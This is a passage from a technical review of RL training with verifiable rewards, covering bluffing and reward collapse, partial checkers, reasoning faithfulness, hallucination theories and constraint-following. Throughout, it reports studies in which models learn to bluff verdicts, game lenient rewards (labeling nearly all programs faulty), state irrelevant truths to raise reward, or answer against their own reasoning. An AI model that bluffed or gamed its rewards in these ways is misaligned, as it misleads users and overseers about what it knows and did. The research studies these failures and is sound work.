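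When the generous phase used the lottery instead, the success rate didn't improve, and after the cut, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. This suggests that the checker matters even while the reward is generous, though each version of the schedule had only one run. The evidence at depth 3 comes from the same three sharpened runs described above, with sharpening as the generous phase, so it isn't separate confirmation.

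Arora and colleagues change the training objective instead of the schedule. Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\big(1 - P(\text{error})\big)$$

where c is the value of the safe fallback. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that has almost stopped trying still gets a strong push to try again. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to adjust its caution to an instruction in the prompt. On AIME problems, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct ones by only 3.1 percentage points, compared with an instruction always to answer. This works for abstention because the checker can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. It wouldn't by itself solve the code reviewer's problem, where the reward can't tell an honest CORRECT from a bluff.

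### What a collapsed model still represents

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether models that had collapsed into calling every problem derivable still distinguished derivable from underivable problems internally. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on the depth-2 Datalog model before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one derivable and one underivable problem, the probe ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

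The collapse did change the activations. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55–98% of the underivable problems as derivable, in line with the models' new answers. The scores of the underivable problems had risen above the cutoff but remained below those of the derivable ones.

This is good evidence that the information survived. It justifies the word "bluff" only in a limited sense, because a probe can detect a distinction that the model doesn't use when it answers. The result also suggests that later training could restore honesty without reteaching the task, but Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try that on a collapsed model.

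### Checkers that miss some errors

All of these models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. The reward was also artificial, since Bottman and Oblomkov had tests that would have exposed every buggy program and chose not to run them when a model answered CORRECT. On Datalog, where a program can check both verdicts, rewarding only valid certificates prevented the problem, and models trained that way stayed at least 90% honest.

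They also prove that a checker-based reward can favor bluffing on underivable problems or on derivable ones, but not both. It favors bluffing on underivable problems only if an unsupported DERIVABLE receives a higher reward than an unsupported UNDERIVABLE, and on derivable problems only if the unsupported DERIVABLE receives a lower one.

A code reviewer can't avoid the problem so easily. If CORRECT earned no reward, the model would probably learn to call everything buggy. A more realistic scheme would reward CORRECT only if the program passed the available tests, so a bluff would be rewarded only when the tests missed the bug. If the tests miss a share m of bugs and the model can't predict which, a bluff earns mb on average. Once κ has faded, training then favors attempts over bluffs if pr is greater than mb.

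Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often such partial checkers miss wrong answers. On three programming benchmarks, the public tests missed 9–18% of the wrong solutions written by two small Qwen models. With r = b, a reviewer's attempts would have to succeed only 9–18% of the time to beat bluffing. Simple rule checks missed 44–65% of wrong answers to logic puzzles, and models checking their own olympiad answers missed about 90%.

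Partial checks also cause trouble when a model is trained to solve problems. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a deliberately simple case in which a model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker looks only at the last pair. An answer with five wrong pairs can get the same reward as a perfect one. On two of the three programming benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined, 20–26% of the solutions that passed the public tests were wrong. On the third, about two thirds were wrong.

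Xu and colleagues' remedy is to learn only from failures. Their method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. It also skips groups in which every answer failed, because such a group gives no sign that the model can do better. Whether this helps depends on how many attempts the user can make. These are the shares of CodeContests problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once:

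| Attempts allowed | Before training | GRPO | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 37% | 27% |
| 16 | 41% | 44% | 50% |
| 512 | 51% | 49% | 67% |

Learning only from failures kept the model's answers varied, which is useful when someone can test many of them. For a user who sees only one answer, ordinary GRPO was much better, even though it sometimes rewarded wrong programs.

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger code reviewer, with 35 billion parameters. At first they rewarded it only for matching the official verdict on each program. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could earn a high reward by labeling nearly all of them faulty. Its reward rose while its accuracy on new programs stayed at 56–58%, and it went from running code about five times per program to less than once.

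Their final reward gives only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program and up to 0.95 more for the evidence, mostly for an input that makes the program fail. Accepting a program scores 1 only if the official tests accept it too. With training, accuracy rose from 71% to 87%, and the share of faulty programs for which the model found a working counterexample rose from 41% to 63%. An extra penalty for accepting faulty programs made the model more cautious, much as penalties for wrong answers do. On hard problems, 81% of the programs it accepted were correct, up from 78%, but it accepted 63% of the correct programs, down from 77%.

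The official tests provide the check on CORRECT that Bottman and Oblomkov's reward lacks, but they can miss bugs too. The trained model rejected one program that had a perfect official score after finding a loop whose running time grew with the square of the number of identical cows in the input. It built a test with 200,000 identical cows, on which the program needed 40 billion steps and exceeded the time limit.

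## What happens to the reasoning when only the final answer is graded?

Suppose a model is asked what year the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died. It reasons that Freddie Mercury, the drummer of Queen, wrote the song and died in 1991. The year is right, but Mercury was the band's singer. An outcome reward gives this response full marks, and because every token in it gets the same advantage, training also makes the false word "drummer" more likely.

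Whether such errors build up depends on the model's other attempts. Suppose four of eight responses call Mercury a drummer, four call him a singer, and half of the eight give the right year. Each response with the right year then has an advantage of +1, and each of the others has −1. If two of the "drummer" responses give the right year, their advantages cancel out. If only one does, they add up to 1 − 3 = −2 and the error becomes less likely. If three do, the sum is +2 and the error becomes more likely. An outcome reward therefore discourages false steps that lead to wrong answers, reinforces those that tend to accompany right ones, and on average has no effect on the rest.

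Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *FaithRL* that grading only the final answer makes bad reasoning more likely when it happens to reach the right answer, and makes correct steps less likely when an otherwise sound derivation ends in a slip. Ren, Qiao and colleagues likewise warn in *KnowRL* that outcome rewards can reinforce fabricated reasoning.

While training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that came with documents, Gui and colleagues also measured the share of its reasoning steps that relied on the evidence needed for the answer. The share was 51.4% at the start and did not meaningfully improve with ordinary GRPO, although correct responses on the test set rose from 59% to 79%. This is roughly what one would expect if the reward has no effect on most unsupported steps, and it isn't evidence that the reward made the reasoning worse.

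### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng make the stronger claim that outcome rewards cause hallucination through their effect on training dynamics. Their paper, later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), gives three theorems about a model that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

The variance theorem concerns the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the model's parameters. In the simplest version of the algorithm, a sampled answer contributes a push *g* if it is correct, which happens with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise. The average push is *pg*, and its variance is

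$$p(1-p)\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Li and Ng state that this variance is extremely high when *p* is small. In fact it peaks at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.25‖g‖², and at *p* = 0.01 it is only about 0.01‖g‖². The quantity that does become large is the variance relative to the square of the average push:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This ratio is 1 at *p* = 0.5 and 99 at *p* = 0.01. Li and Ng make the comparison with the mean in their proof but not in their theorem. Averaging over independent attempts also reduces the noise. With 990 attempts, the ratio falls from 99 to 0.1.

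Learning from very hard problems is slow. When a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, about 92% of GRPO groups of eight contain no correct answer and so provide no learning signal. Noise in the updates doesn't favor false statements over true ones, but it might still damage a model's knowledge at random. If so, we would expect the models whose parameters changed most to hallucinate most.

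Yao and colleagues measured how far training moved models' parameters and did not find that larger movements went with larger losses of knowledge. DeepMath-Zero, which had reinforcement learning without a cold start, lost 20 points on TriviaQA, while GLM-4-Z1-32B gained almost 3. Yet DeepMath-Zero's parameters moved on average only about 1/290 as far from its base model as GLM-4-Z1-32B's did from its own. The comparison is crude because the models differ in size and family, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning overwrote a large part of what DeepMath-Zero knew.

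#### Does training keep the model uncertain?

According to Li and Ng's entropy theorem, a model must keep its entropy above some minimum to avoid getting stuck. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is near zero if the model almost always picks the same token. Li and Ng argue that maintaining this spread makes hallucination more likely, because the model has to keep sampling low-confidence answers.

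This is a condition for successful exploration, and nothing guarantees that training will meet it. In practice entropy often falls. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and its entropy dropped quickly to a low level. It also fell on prompts from outside mathematics, though by less. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes this collapse as a consistent finding for GRPO-style training. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such runs, in which performance *R* rises as entropy *H* falls:

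$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The formula doesn't always hold. When Jin and colleagues added a bonus that held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two Qwen models with six RLVR algorithms each and found that ranking the algorithms by entropy didn't give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. One algorithm drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71% of MATH-500.

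The danger for truthfulness seems to come from too little entropy, which is the reverse of what Li and Ng suggest. Jin and colleagues compared the probabilities their model gave to its correct and incorrect responses. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them, so the model became more confident and its confidence became less informative. Changing the training objective to lower entropy made the overconfidence worse, while changing it to raise entropy made it milder. This is better evidence than a correlation, although it comes from a single model trained on mathematics.

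Jin and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Each success raises the probability of whatever wording the model used, which makes alternatives less likely.

One of Yu and colleagues' results does fit Li and Ng's idea that uncertainty is associated with error. Token entropy was higher in failed responses than in successful ones for all 12 models they compared, and the difference was statistically clear for 10 of them in a stricter comparison on shared questions. But this doesn't show that training made the models less certain.

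#### Confidently wrong dead ends

The last theorem is that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. This is true, and is the extreme case of a silent group. Because the reward of zero is the lowest possible, this state is better described as a flat region of minimum reward than as a "spurious local optimum", Li and Ng's term. A real model only comes close to this state, because every answer keeps some probability.

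The theorem explains why RLVR can leave an existing error in place, but not how RLVR would create one. On a problem with a 0-or-1 reward, a wrong answer never scores above its group's average, so the model must have learned the error in pretraining or from other problems.

In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an algorithm called Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every attempt failed, most updates carried no signal, and the model stayed stuck giving no answer, which is different from being confidently wrong.

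All three theorems are about the problems in the training set, where *p* is the chance of solving, say, a geometry problem. Li and Ng give no argument that a low *p* in geometry should make a model invent someone's birthday. The incentive to guess is a more plausible cause of factual errors, since guessing is a general habit that can carry over between subjects, and Shi and colleagues observed its effect on factual questions directly.

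### Errors inside the chain of thought

Li and Ng read 200 DeepSeek-R1 errors and found faulty reasoning steps behind most of them. They also found three other kinds of error. The most common of these was an answer that didn't follow from correct reasoning. In other cases, R1 reasoned correctly far enough to answer, but continued and ended up with something false. The rest included incomplete responses.

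Li and Ng suspect that the outcome reward contributes to false reasoning steps, because it ignores intermediate steps. But all 200 responses they examined ended in a wrong answer, which an outcome reward does discourage. To find false steps that go unpenalized, they would have had to read responses in which R1 answered correctly.

Yao and colleagues looked for two specific faults in the wrong answers of three reasoning models, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In flaw repetition, the model keeps restating one mistaken idea in new words. Asked what Daemon Targaryen says about fear in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated variations on "Life is a game of fear" until it ran out of space, and never answered. In a think-answer mismatch, the answer contradicts the reasoning. A distilled Qwen model decided in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard had founded the jazz band Red Hot Peppers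 and then answered Fred Hager. (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as correct, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton, so the reasoning was wrong too.)

The table gives the percentage of each model's wrong answers that showed each fault.

| Model | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (cold start, then RL) | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
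| DeepMath-Zero (RL only) | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Distilled Qwen | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The mismatches are consistent with an outcome reward, which gives full credit to a right answer even if it contradicts the reasoning. A cold start shows the model thousands of solutions in which the reasoning and the answer agree. But there is only one model per training route, so the differences could have other causes. Yao and colleagues also give the distilled model's size as 7 billion parameters in one place and 32 billion in another, so it is unclear which model it was.

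These faults can't account for all of the lost accuracy. DeepMath-Zero got about 66% of the TriviaQA questions wrong. If 14.7% of those wrong answers showed repetition and 4.3% a mismatch, the two faults affected at most 12 or 13 of every 100 questions. Accuracy fell by 20 points, so even if the model would have answered all of the affected questions correctly without the faults, more than a third of the drop would remain unexplained.

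Yao and colleagues next asked whether the models' confidence still matched their accuracy. They put each TriviaQA question to a model ten times and took the share of responses that agreed on the most common answer as its confidence. These are the calibration errors, where lower is better:

| Reasoning model | Comparison model | Reasoning model's error |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 0.146 | 0.120 |
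| DeepMath-Zero | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B (distilled) | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled from R1 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Calibration improved only for GLM, the model from the full route. But GLM started with the worst calibration, and its final error is almost the same as that of the Qwen model distilled from R1, so the table is weak evidence for ranking the routes.

The probing experiment provides even weaker evidence. Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's internal activations, recorded before it began to answer, to predict whether its answer would be correct. They report that the classifier's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and from 53.9% to 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, and conclude that these models had partly lost information about their own uncertainty.

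Those figures are almost certainly wrong, because nine of the ten in the table are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies. MiMo answered only 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a classifier that always predicted "wrong" for it would be right about 84% of the time. Someone probably copied the wrong numbers into the table, and until Yao and colleagues correct it, what these models still represent internally remains unclear. The collapsed Datalog models in *Honesty Is a Race* had kept the relevant distinction.

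### FSPO: checking each sentence

If the trouble is that nobody grades the steps, the obvious remedy is to grade them. Li and Ng's method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), splits the reasoning into sentences and compares each with Wikipedia passages that come with the question. The model being trained sees only the question. A separate model, HHEM-2.1, does the checking and gives a sentence +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait" or "Let me check". The reward for the whole response is

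$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 or 0 and $z_1$ to $z_N$ are the sentences.

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual, and FSPO then reverses the sign of the advantage for some sentences. The table shows the result for responses with advantages of +1 and −1.

| Response | Supported sentence | Neutral sentence | Contradicted sentence |
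|---|---|---|---|
| Above average (+1) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Below average (−1) | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The sentence describing Mercury as a drummer would now become less likely even though the year was right. A true sentence about who wrote the song would become more likely even in a response with the wrong year.

The rule has a loophole, because a wrong answer with only supported sentences earns 0 + 1 = 1, the same as a right answer with only neutral ones. A model could raise its reward by stating true but irrelevant facts. Gui and colleagues similarly object that checking facts one by one doesn't ensure that they form an argument. The method also provides no signal for leaving a dead end when all the total rewards in the group are equal, because the advantage is then 0 and reversing its sign changes nothing. Li and Ng's claim that the method always provides this signal if any sentence is supported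 or contradicted therefore holds only when the total rewards differ.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions, with checks on the reasoning steps, and about 8,000 mathematics problems, with a reward based only on the final answer. The scores before and after training are percentages of truthful or correct answers.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
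|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 89.5 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 77.5 → 86.2 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

The gains are large on both kinds of test, but they include everything the models learned from ordinary RLVR on mathematics. Some of the HaluEval gain may also have little to do with facts. Random guessing between the test's two candidate answers would score 50%, and all three models started below that. They may have often picked the plausible false answer or failed to answer in the required form.

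Li and Ng isolated the effect of the step checks by comparing FSPO with plain GRPO on the same data, using Qwen2.5-7B. FSPO stayed ahead on both MATH-500 and HaluEval throughout training. It also beat a version that added the factuality scores to the reward without reversing any signs, so it matters which sentences get the credit. HaluEval accuracy improved with up to 2,000 factual questions but was mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000, and at 8,000 mathematics performance also got worse.

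Gui and colleagues reran FSPO with its official code, changing only the batch size, and got mixed results. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FSPO training slightly lowered correct responses, from 67.8% to 66.0%, and raised false ones from 16.2% to 18.3%. On Llama, it cut false responses from 30.4% to 11.8%, compared with 16.1% for plain GRPO, but gave fewer correct ones. However, Gui and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their test supplied documents, whereas Li and Ng's models answered from memory.

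### FaithRL: crediting only supported steps

Gui and colleagues' method, FaithRL, counts a reasoning step as supported only if it is true and rests on the evidence needed for the answer. When a response scores above average, only its supported steps gain probability; otherwise, only its unsupported steps can lose probability. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a lucky guess with no supported steps, or penalize the supported steps in a derivation that goes wrong at the end.

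FaithRL also changes the outcome reward. Before training, Gui and colleagues measure the model's share of correct responses, $x_0$, and of false ones, $y_0$. In training, a correct response earns $+y_0$, a needless "I don't know" earns 0 and a false answer earns $-x_0$. This is the penalty rule again, with $L = x_0/y_0$, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{x_0}{x_0 + y_0}$$

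The confidence threshold for answering is higher for a model that starts out more reliable. Based on the two models' starting rates on MuSiQue, their training set, the threshold would be about 78% for Qwen and 62% for Llama.

Some questions lacked a necessary document, so the correct response to them was "I don't know." The table gives the percentage of correct and false responses, averaged over MuSiQue and two datasets the models hadn't trained on. The remaining responses were needless refusals.

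| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama: false | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.3 | 30.4 | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 80.7 | 16.1 | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| TruthRL | 81.2 | 13.1 | 82.2 | 9.3 |
| FaithRL | 84.3 | 9.8 | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Even the plain outcome reward lowered false responses here, presumably because the training data included questions for which abstaining was correct. FaithRL lowered them further without reducing the average share of correct responses by more than half a point. But Qwen became more cautious on the MuSiQue questions that had an answer, getting 54.2% right and 9.1% wrong with FaithRL, compared with 65.9% right and 23.5% wrong with GRPO. Gains on the questions without an answer offset this drop in correct responses.

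Gui and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on Qwen. The new outcome reward alone cut false responses from 14.4% to 8.8%, and the step rule alone cut them to 12.0%. Each alone also lowered correct responses by 3 to 5 points, but combining them reversed almost all of that drop. So most of the reduction in false responses comes from penalizing wrong answers, and the step rule improves the final answers mainly by limiting how many correct responses are lost to the resulting caution.

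Its effect on the reasoning is much larger. The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while neither TruthRL nor GRPO meaningfully improved it. Supported reasoning was also a good sign of a sound answer, but even when every step was supported, the trained model still gave a false answer about 4% of the time.

Some of this carried over to mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. On GSM8K the FaithRL model solved 86.9% of the problems and the GRPO model 72.3%. Gui and colleagues don't report the untrained model's score, so FaithRL may have improved the model's mathematics or only prevented a loss. They credit better reasoning within correct answers, citing a rise in supported steps from 52.3% to 68.3% of all steps. But that share also rises when more answers are correct. Within correct answers alone, it rose from 72.7% to 79.5%.

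The checking adds only 13.7% to the GPU time, but the evidence it requires is harder to obtain. FSPO needs reference passages for every factual question, and FaithRL needs a list of the exact facts that lead to the answer. MuSiQue provides such a list because each of its questions was built from a chain of simpler ones. For the question about "Crazy Little Thing Called Love", the list has two entries, that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. If a model correctly worked out the year of his death from his birth in 1946 and his age at death, 45, a strict verifier would give those steps no credit because the facts they use aren't on the list.

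## Does training for reasoning make models worse at following constraints?

A user who wants a mathematics problem solved may also want the solution in under 500 words, in Chinese or without commas. If training rewards only a correct final answer, a model could get better at mathematics but worse at following the other instructions.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called MathIF to test whether training for reasoning makes models worse at following constraints. It has 420 problems, from school arithmetic to the AIME, each with one to three constraints. Code can check all 15 kinds of constraint, which include a word limit, a required keyword, an exact number of bullet points and a fixed closing phrase. The main score is the share of problems on which the response meets every constraint, whether or not the answer is correct.

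Of the 23 models tested, Qwen3-14B had the best score, 50.71%, and nine models scored below 20%. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of finished models, those that solved the most problems also tended to meet the most constraints, which conflicts with their claim that models that reason better often struggle more with constraints. The clearest exception was Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning but no cold start. It solved 65% of the problems without constraints, but when constraints were added, it met all of them on only 15%.

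Fu and colleagues also compared three reasoning models with the chat models they came from, using IFEval, a set of 541 everyday prompts with constraints that code can check. The reasoning models scored 12 to 23 points lower. But all three had learned to reason through supervised training, so the drops are not direct evidence about RLVR.

### Four models before and after training

The training experiments are more informative. Fu and colleagues trained copies of four base models on mathematics problems in several ways. The supervised copies learned from about 18,000 long solutions written by QwQ-32B. The reinforcement learning used GRPO and rewarded correct answers, and one version added 0.1 to the reward for placing the reasoning between tags. The table gives the percentage of MathIF problems on which each copy met every constraint.

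| Starting model | Before | Supervised | Supervised, then RL | RL only | RL only, with tag reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |

All four models got worse with RL alone, but most of the drops are small. With 420 problems, a score near 17% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and one near 10% about 1.5. The drop for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 10.00% to 9.52%, amounts to two problems. Only Qwen2.5-7B's loss is hard to attribute to chance. Its score fell from 67 problems to 44, while its average score on mathematics benchmarks more than doubled, from 13.6% to 28.4%.

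Supervised training lowered the same model's score more, to 33 problems. Reinforcement learning after the supervised stage changed no model's score by more than three problems.

The starting models were all base models that followed constraints poorly, failing at least 84% of the problems. A score of 8% may be close to what a model gets by ignoring constraints, since many answers will stay under a word limit or avoid a forbidden word by accident. If so, the scores had little room to fall further, and we can't learn from these experiments how much RLVR harms a model that follows constraints well.

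The small reward for tags brought Qwen2.5-7B most of the way back, to 14.52%, though it also lowered the mathematics score to 24.8%. The reward did not depend on meeting the user's constraints. The tags may have raised the score by changing which text counts as the answer. If the grader discards tagged reasoning, a ban on commas applies only to the short answer that follows, so the model would score higher without getting better at following constraints. The gain could also be partly chance, because it is less than two standard errors and the other three models changed by six problems at most.

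### Starting from better-behaved models

Two later experiments began with models that already met most constraints. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO and another on solutions by Qwen3-32B. They used only mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with the same starting model, using problems that Huan and colleagues had collected, and added Google's Gemma-3-12B, a finished chat model. These are the IFEval scores in percent:

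| Study | Starting model | Before | RL | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

The two studies found different effects of RL on the same model. A score in this range has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain of 0.8 points is indistinguishable from noise, while the loss of 6.6 is probably real. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set lowered the score slightly further, to 56.7%. These results suggest that RLVR on mathematics lowers a model's constraint-following score by anywhere from zero to several points.

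In every comparison here, supervised training on long solutions weakens constraint-following far more. This matters for real systems because a cold start is this kind of training. Developers usually follow a cold start with more training, including some on following instructions, so the finished model may not show the same loss.

To explain the difference, Cheng and colleagues propose that RL raises the probability of every strategy that leads to correct answers on the training problems and otherwise keeps the model's preferences, whereas supervised training favors only the strategies in the demonstrations. A strategy that suits mathematics can then displace one that another task needs. Their RL model used fewer distinct strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but they didn't trace the loss on IFEval to this.

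### The same model with and without reasoning

Reasoning before answering might itself make a model miss constraints, so training isn't the only possible cause. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly by comparing each model's direct answers with its answers when prompted to think step by step about the constraints. The tests used IFEval and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 harder requests whose constraints depend on one another.

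Li and colleagues found that all but one of the models they tested met fewer constraints on IFEval when they reasoned first, and all of them did on ComplexBench. The size of the drop varied widely. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The paper also compares DeepSeek-V3, which scored 85.2%, with R1, which scored 83.3%. It describes such drops as consistent, but this one could be due to chance, and R1 had much more training than V3.

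A reading of the responses showed that reasoning helped models with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual demands about wording, such as using exactly 15 capitalized words. It hurt when models planned the content and forgot a simple rule, such as a word limit, or when they added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply meant to be entirely in another language.

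One of the paper's examples casts some doubt on the measurements. A user asked Claude for a comma-free Italian haiku about a yacht, and the poem had no commas. The response still failed because the reasoning before the poem contained commas. Any drop in scores of this kind comes from grading the reasoning as if it were the answer.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoided this problem by removing the reasoning before scoring. The study ran IFEval on models whose thinking can be switched on or off, with the same weights and prompts in both modes. Thinking lowered the scores of all five Qwen3 models by 0.55 to 3.52 points. It raised the scores of three of the four Tencent Hunyuan models and left the fourth unchanged.

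These averages are small partly because gains on some prompts offset losses on others. With thinking, the smallest Qwen3 model passed about 45 prompts it had failed without it, and failed about 64 it had passed. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints by how Qwen3 had done on them. Thinking helped with what the study calls planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of the response, and hurt precision, where one stray character is enough to fail. Qwen3's own results defined these groups, so the contrast is partly built in for Qwen3. Hunyuan is a fairer test, and thinking raised planning scores by 11 to 20 points and lowered precision scores by 5 to 10 in every Hunyuan model.

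Much of the precision loss seems to come from longer final answers, which have more chances for errors. In Qwen3, the loss was 8.5 points overall but only about 2 points among pairs of answers of similar length.

Results for newer models are also mixed. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters rather than users' constraints, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking in one setting, and thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the easiest tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a model that NVIDIA had trained with rewards for meeting constraints followed instructions more accurately with thinking on, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model worse at following them.

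Li and colleagues tried four remedies for the models they had prompted to reason. Showing worked examples often made the results worse. Having the model review its answer helped most of the stronger models on IFEval but few models on ComplexBench. Letting the model decide whether to reason helped on ComplexBench, though models chose to reason too often. The most consistent remedy was a separate classifier, trained for each model, that predicted whether reasoning would help. It raised Llama-3-8B's score from 59.0% to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% the model got by answering directly. On IFEval, ten of the 13 models listed scored higher when they never reasoned than when the classifier decided.

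### Does long reasoning bury the constraint?

Fu and colleagues suspect that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the constraint and the answer. They found that responses with longer reasoning met fewer constraints. Problem difficulty may explain some of this, because harder problems call for longer reasoning and models ignore constraints most on them. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73% of the easiest problems and 18% of the AIME problems. Some of the longest responses may also have hit the limit of 16,384 tokens before reaching an answer.

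A better test is to vary response length deliberately. Fu and colleagues ran further RL training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, with a different length limit in each run. Responses over the limit received no reward.

| Longest response in training | All constraints met | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73% |
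| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82% |

Between the shortest and longest limits, the model's count fell from 80 problems to 60, a difference of just under two standard errors. No single run differs clearly from the untrained model. However, the share of individual constraints met fell at every step, from 39.9% to 34.1%, which makes the trend more believable. If the trend is real, the lack of a reward for following constraints can't fully explain it, because none of the four runs had one.

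Forcing the same model to think longer, by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, also steadily reduced the share of constraints it met on easy problems.

In another experiment, repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, raised the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met every constraint from 43.81% to 59.29%. That is 65 more problems, far too many to be due to chance. But the share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%, or 26 fewer problems answered correctly.

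This is the best evidence that constraints lose their effect as the reasoning proceeds, but it doesn't prove that distance is the reason. Repeating a constraint also emphasizes it, and Fu and colleagues didn't test a version with both mentions before the reasoning. Following the constraints also may not be what reduced the number of correct answers. With the same treatment, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell from 51.90% to 30.00%, while the share of constraints it met rose by less than a percentage point. The inserted text itself apparently lowered that model's accuracy.

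Other results count against the length explanation. When Li and colleagues compared the length of each chain of thought with how much reasoning had helped or hurt, the correlations were weak, between −0.18 and +0.15. The two most negative correlations on IFEval came from the two models distilled from R1, the kind of model that Fu and colleagues used, but this pattern disappeared on ComplexBench. Huan and colleagues also trained a version of their supervised model on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with thinking switched off. Its IFEval score fell to 41.4%, almost exactly as far as that of the version trained on long reasoning, so long chains of thought can't have caused that drop.

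#### Where the model's attention goes

Li and colleagues examined whether two small models attended less to the constraints after reasoning. When a language model writes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token influences the new one. The average weight on the words that stated the constraints was usually lower when the model reasoned before answering.

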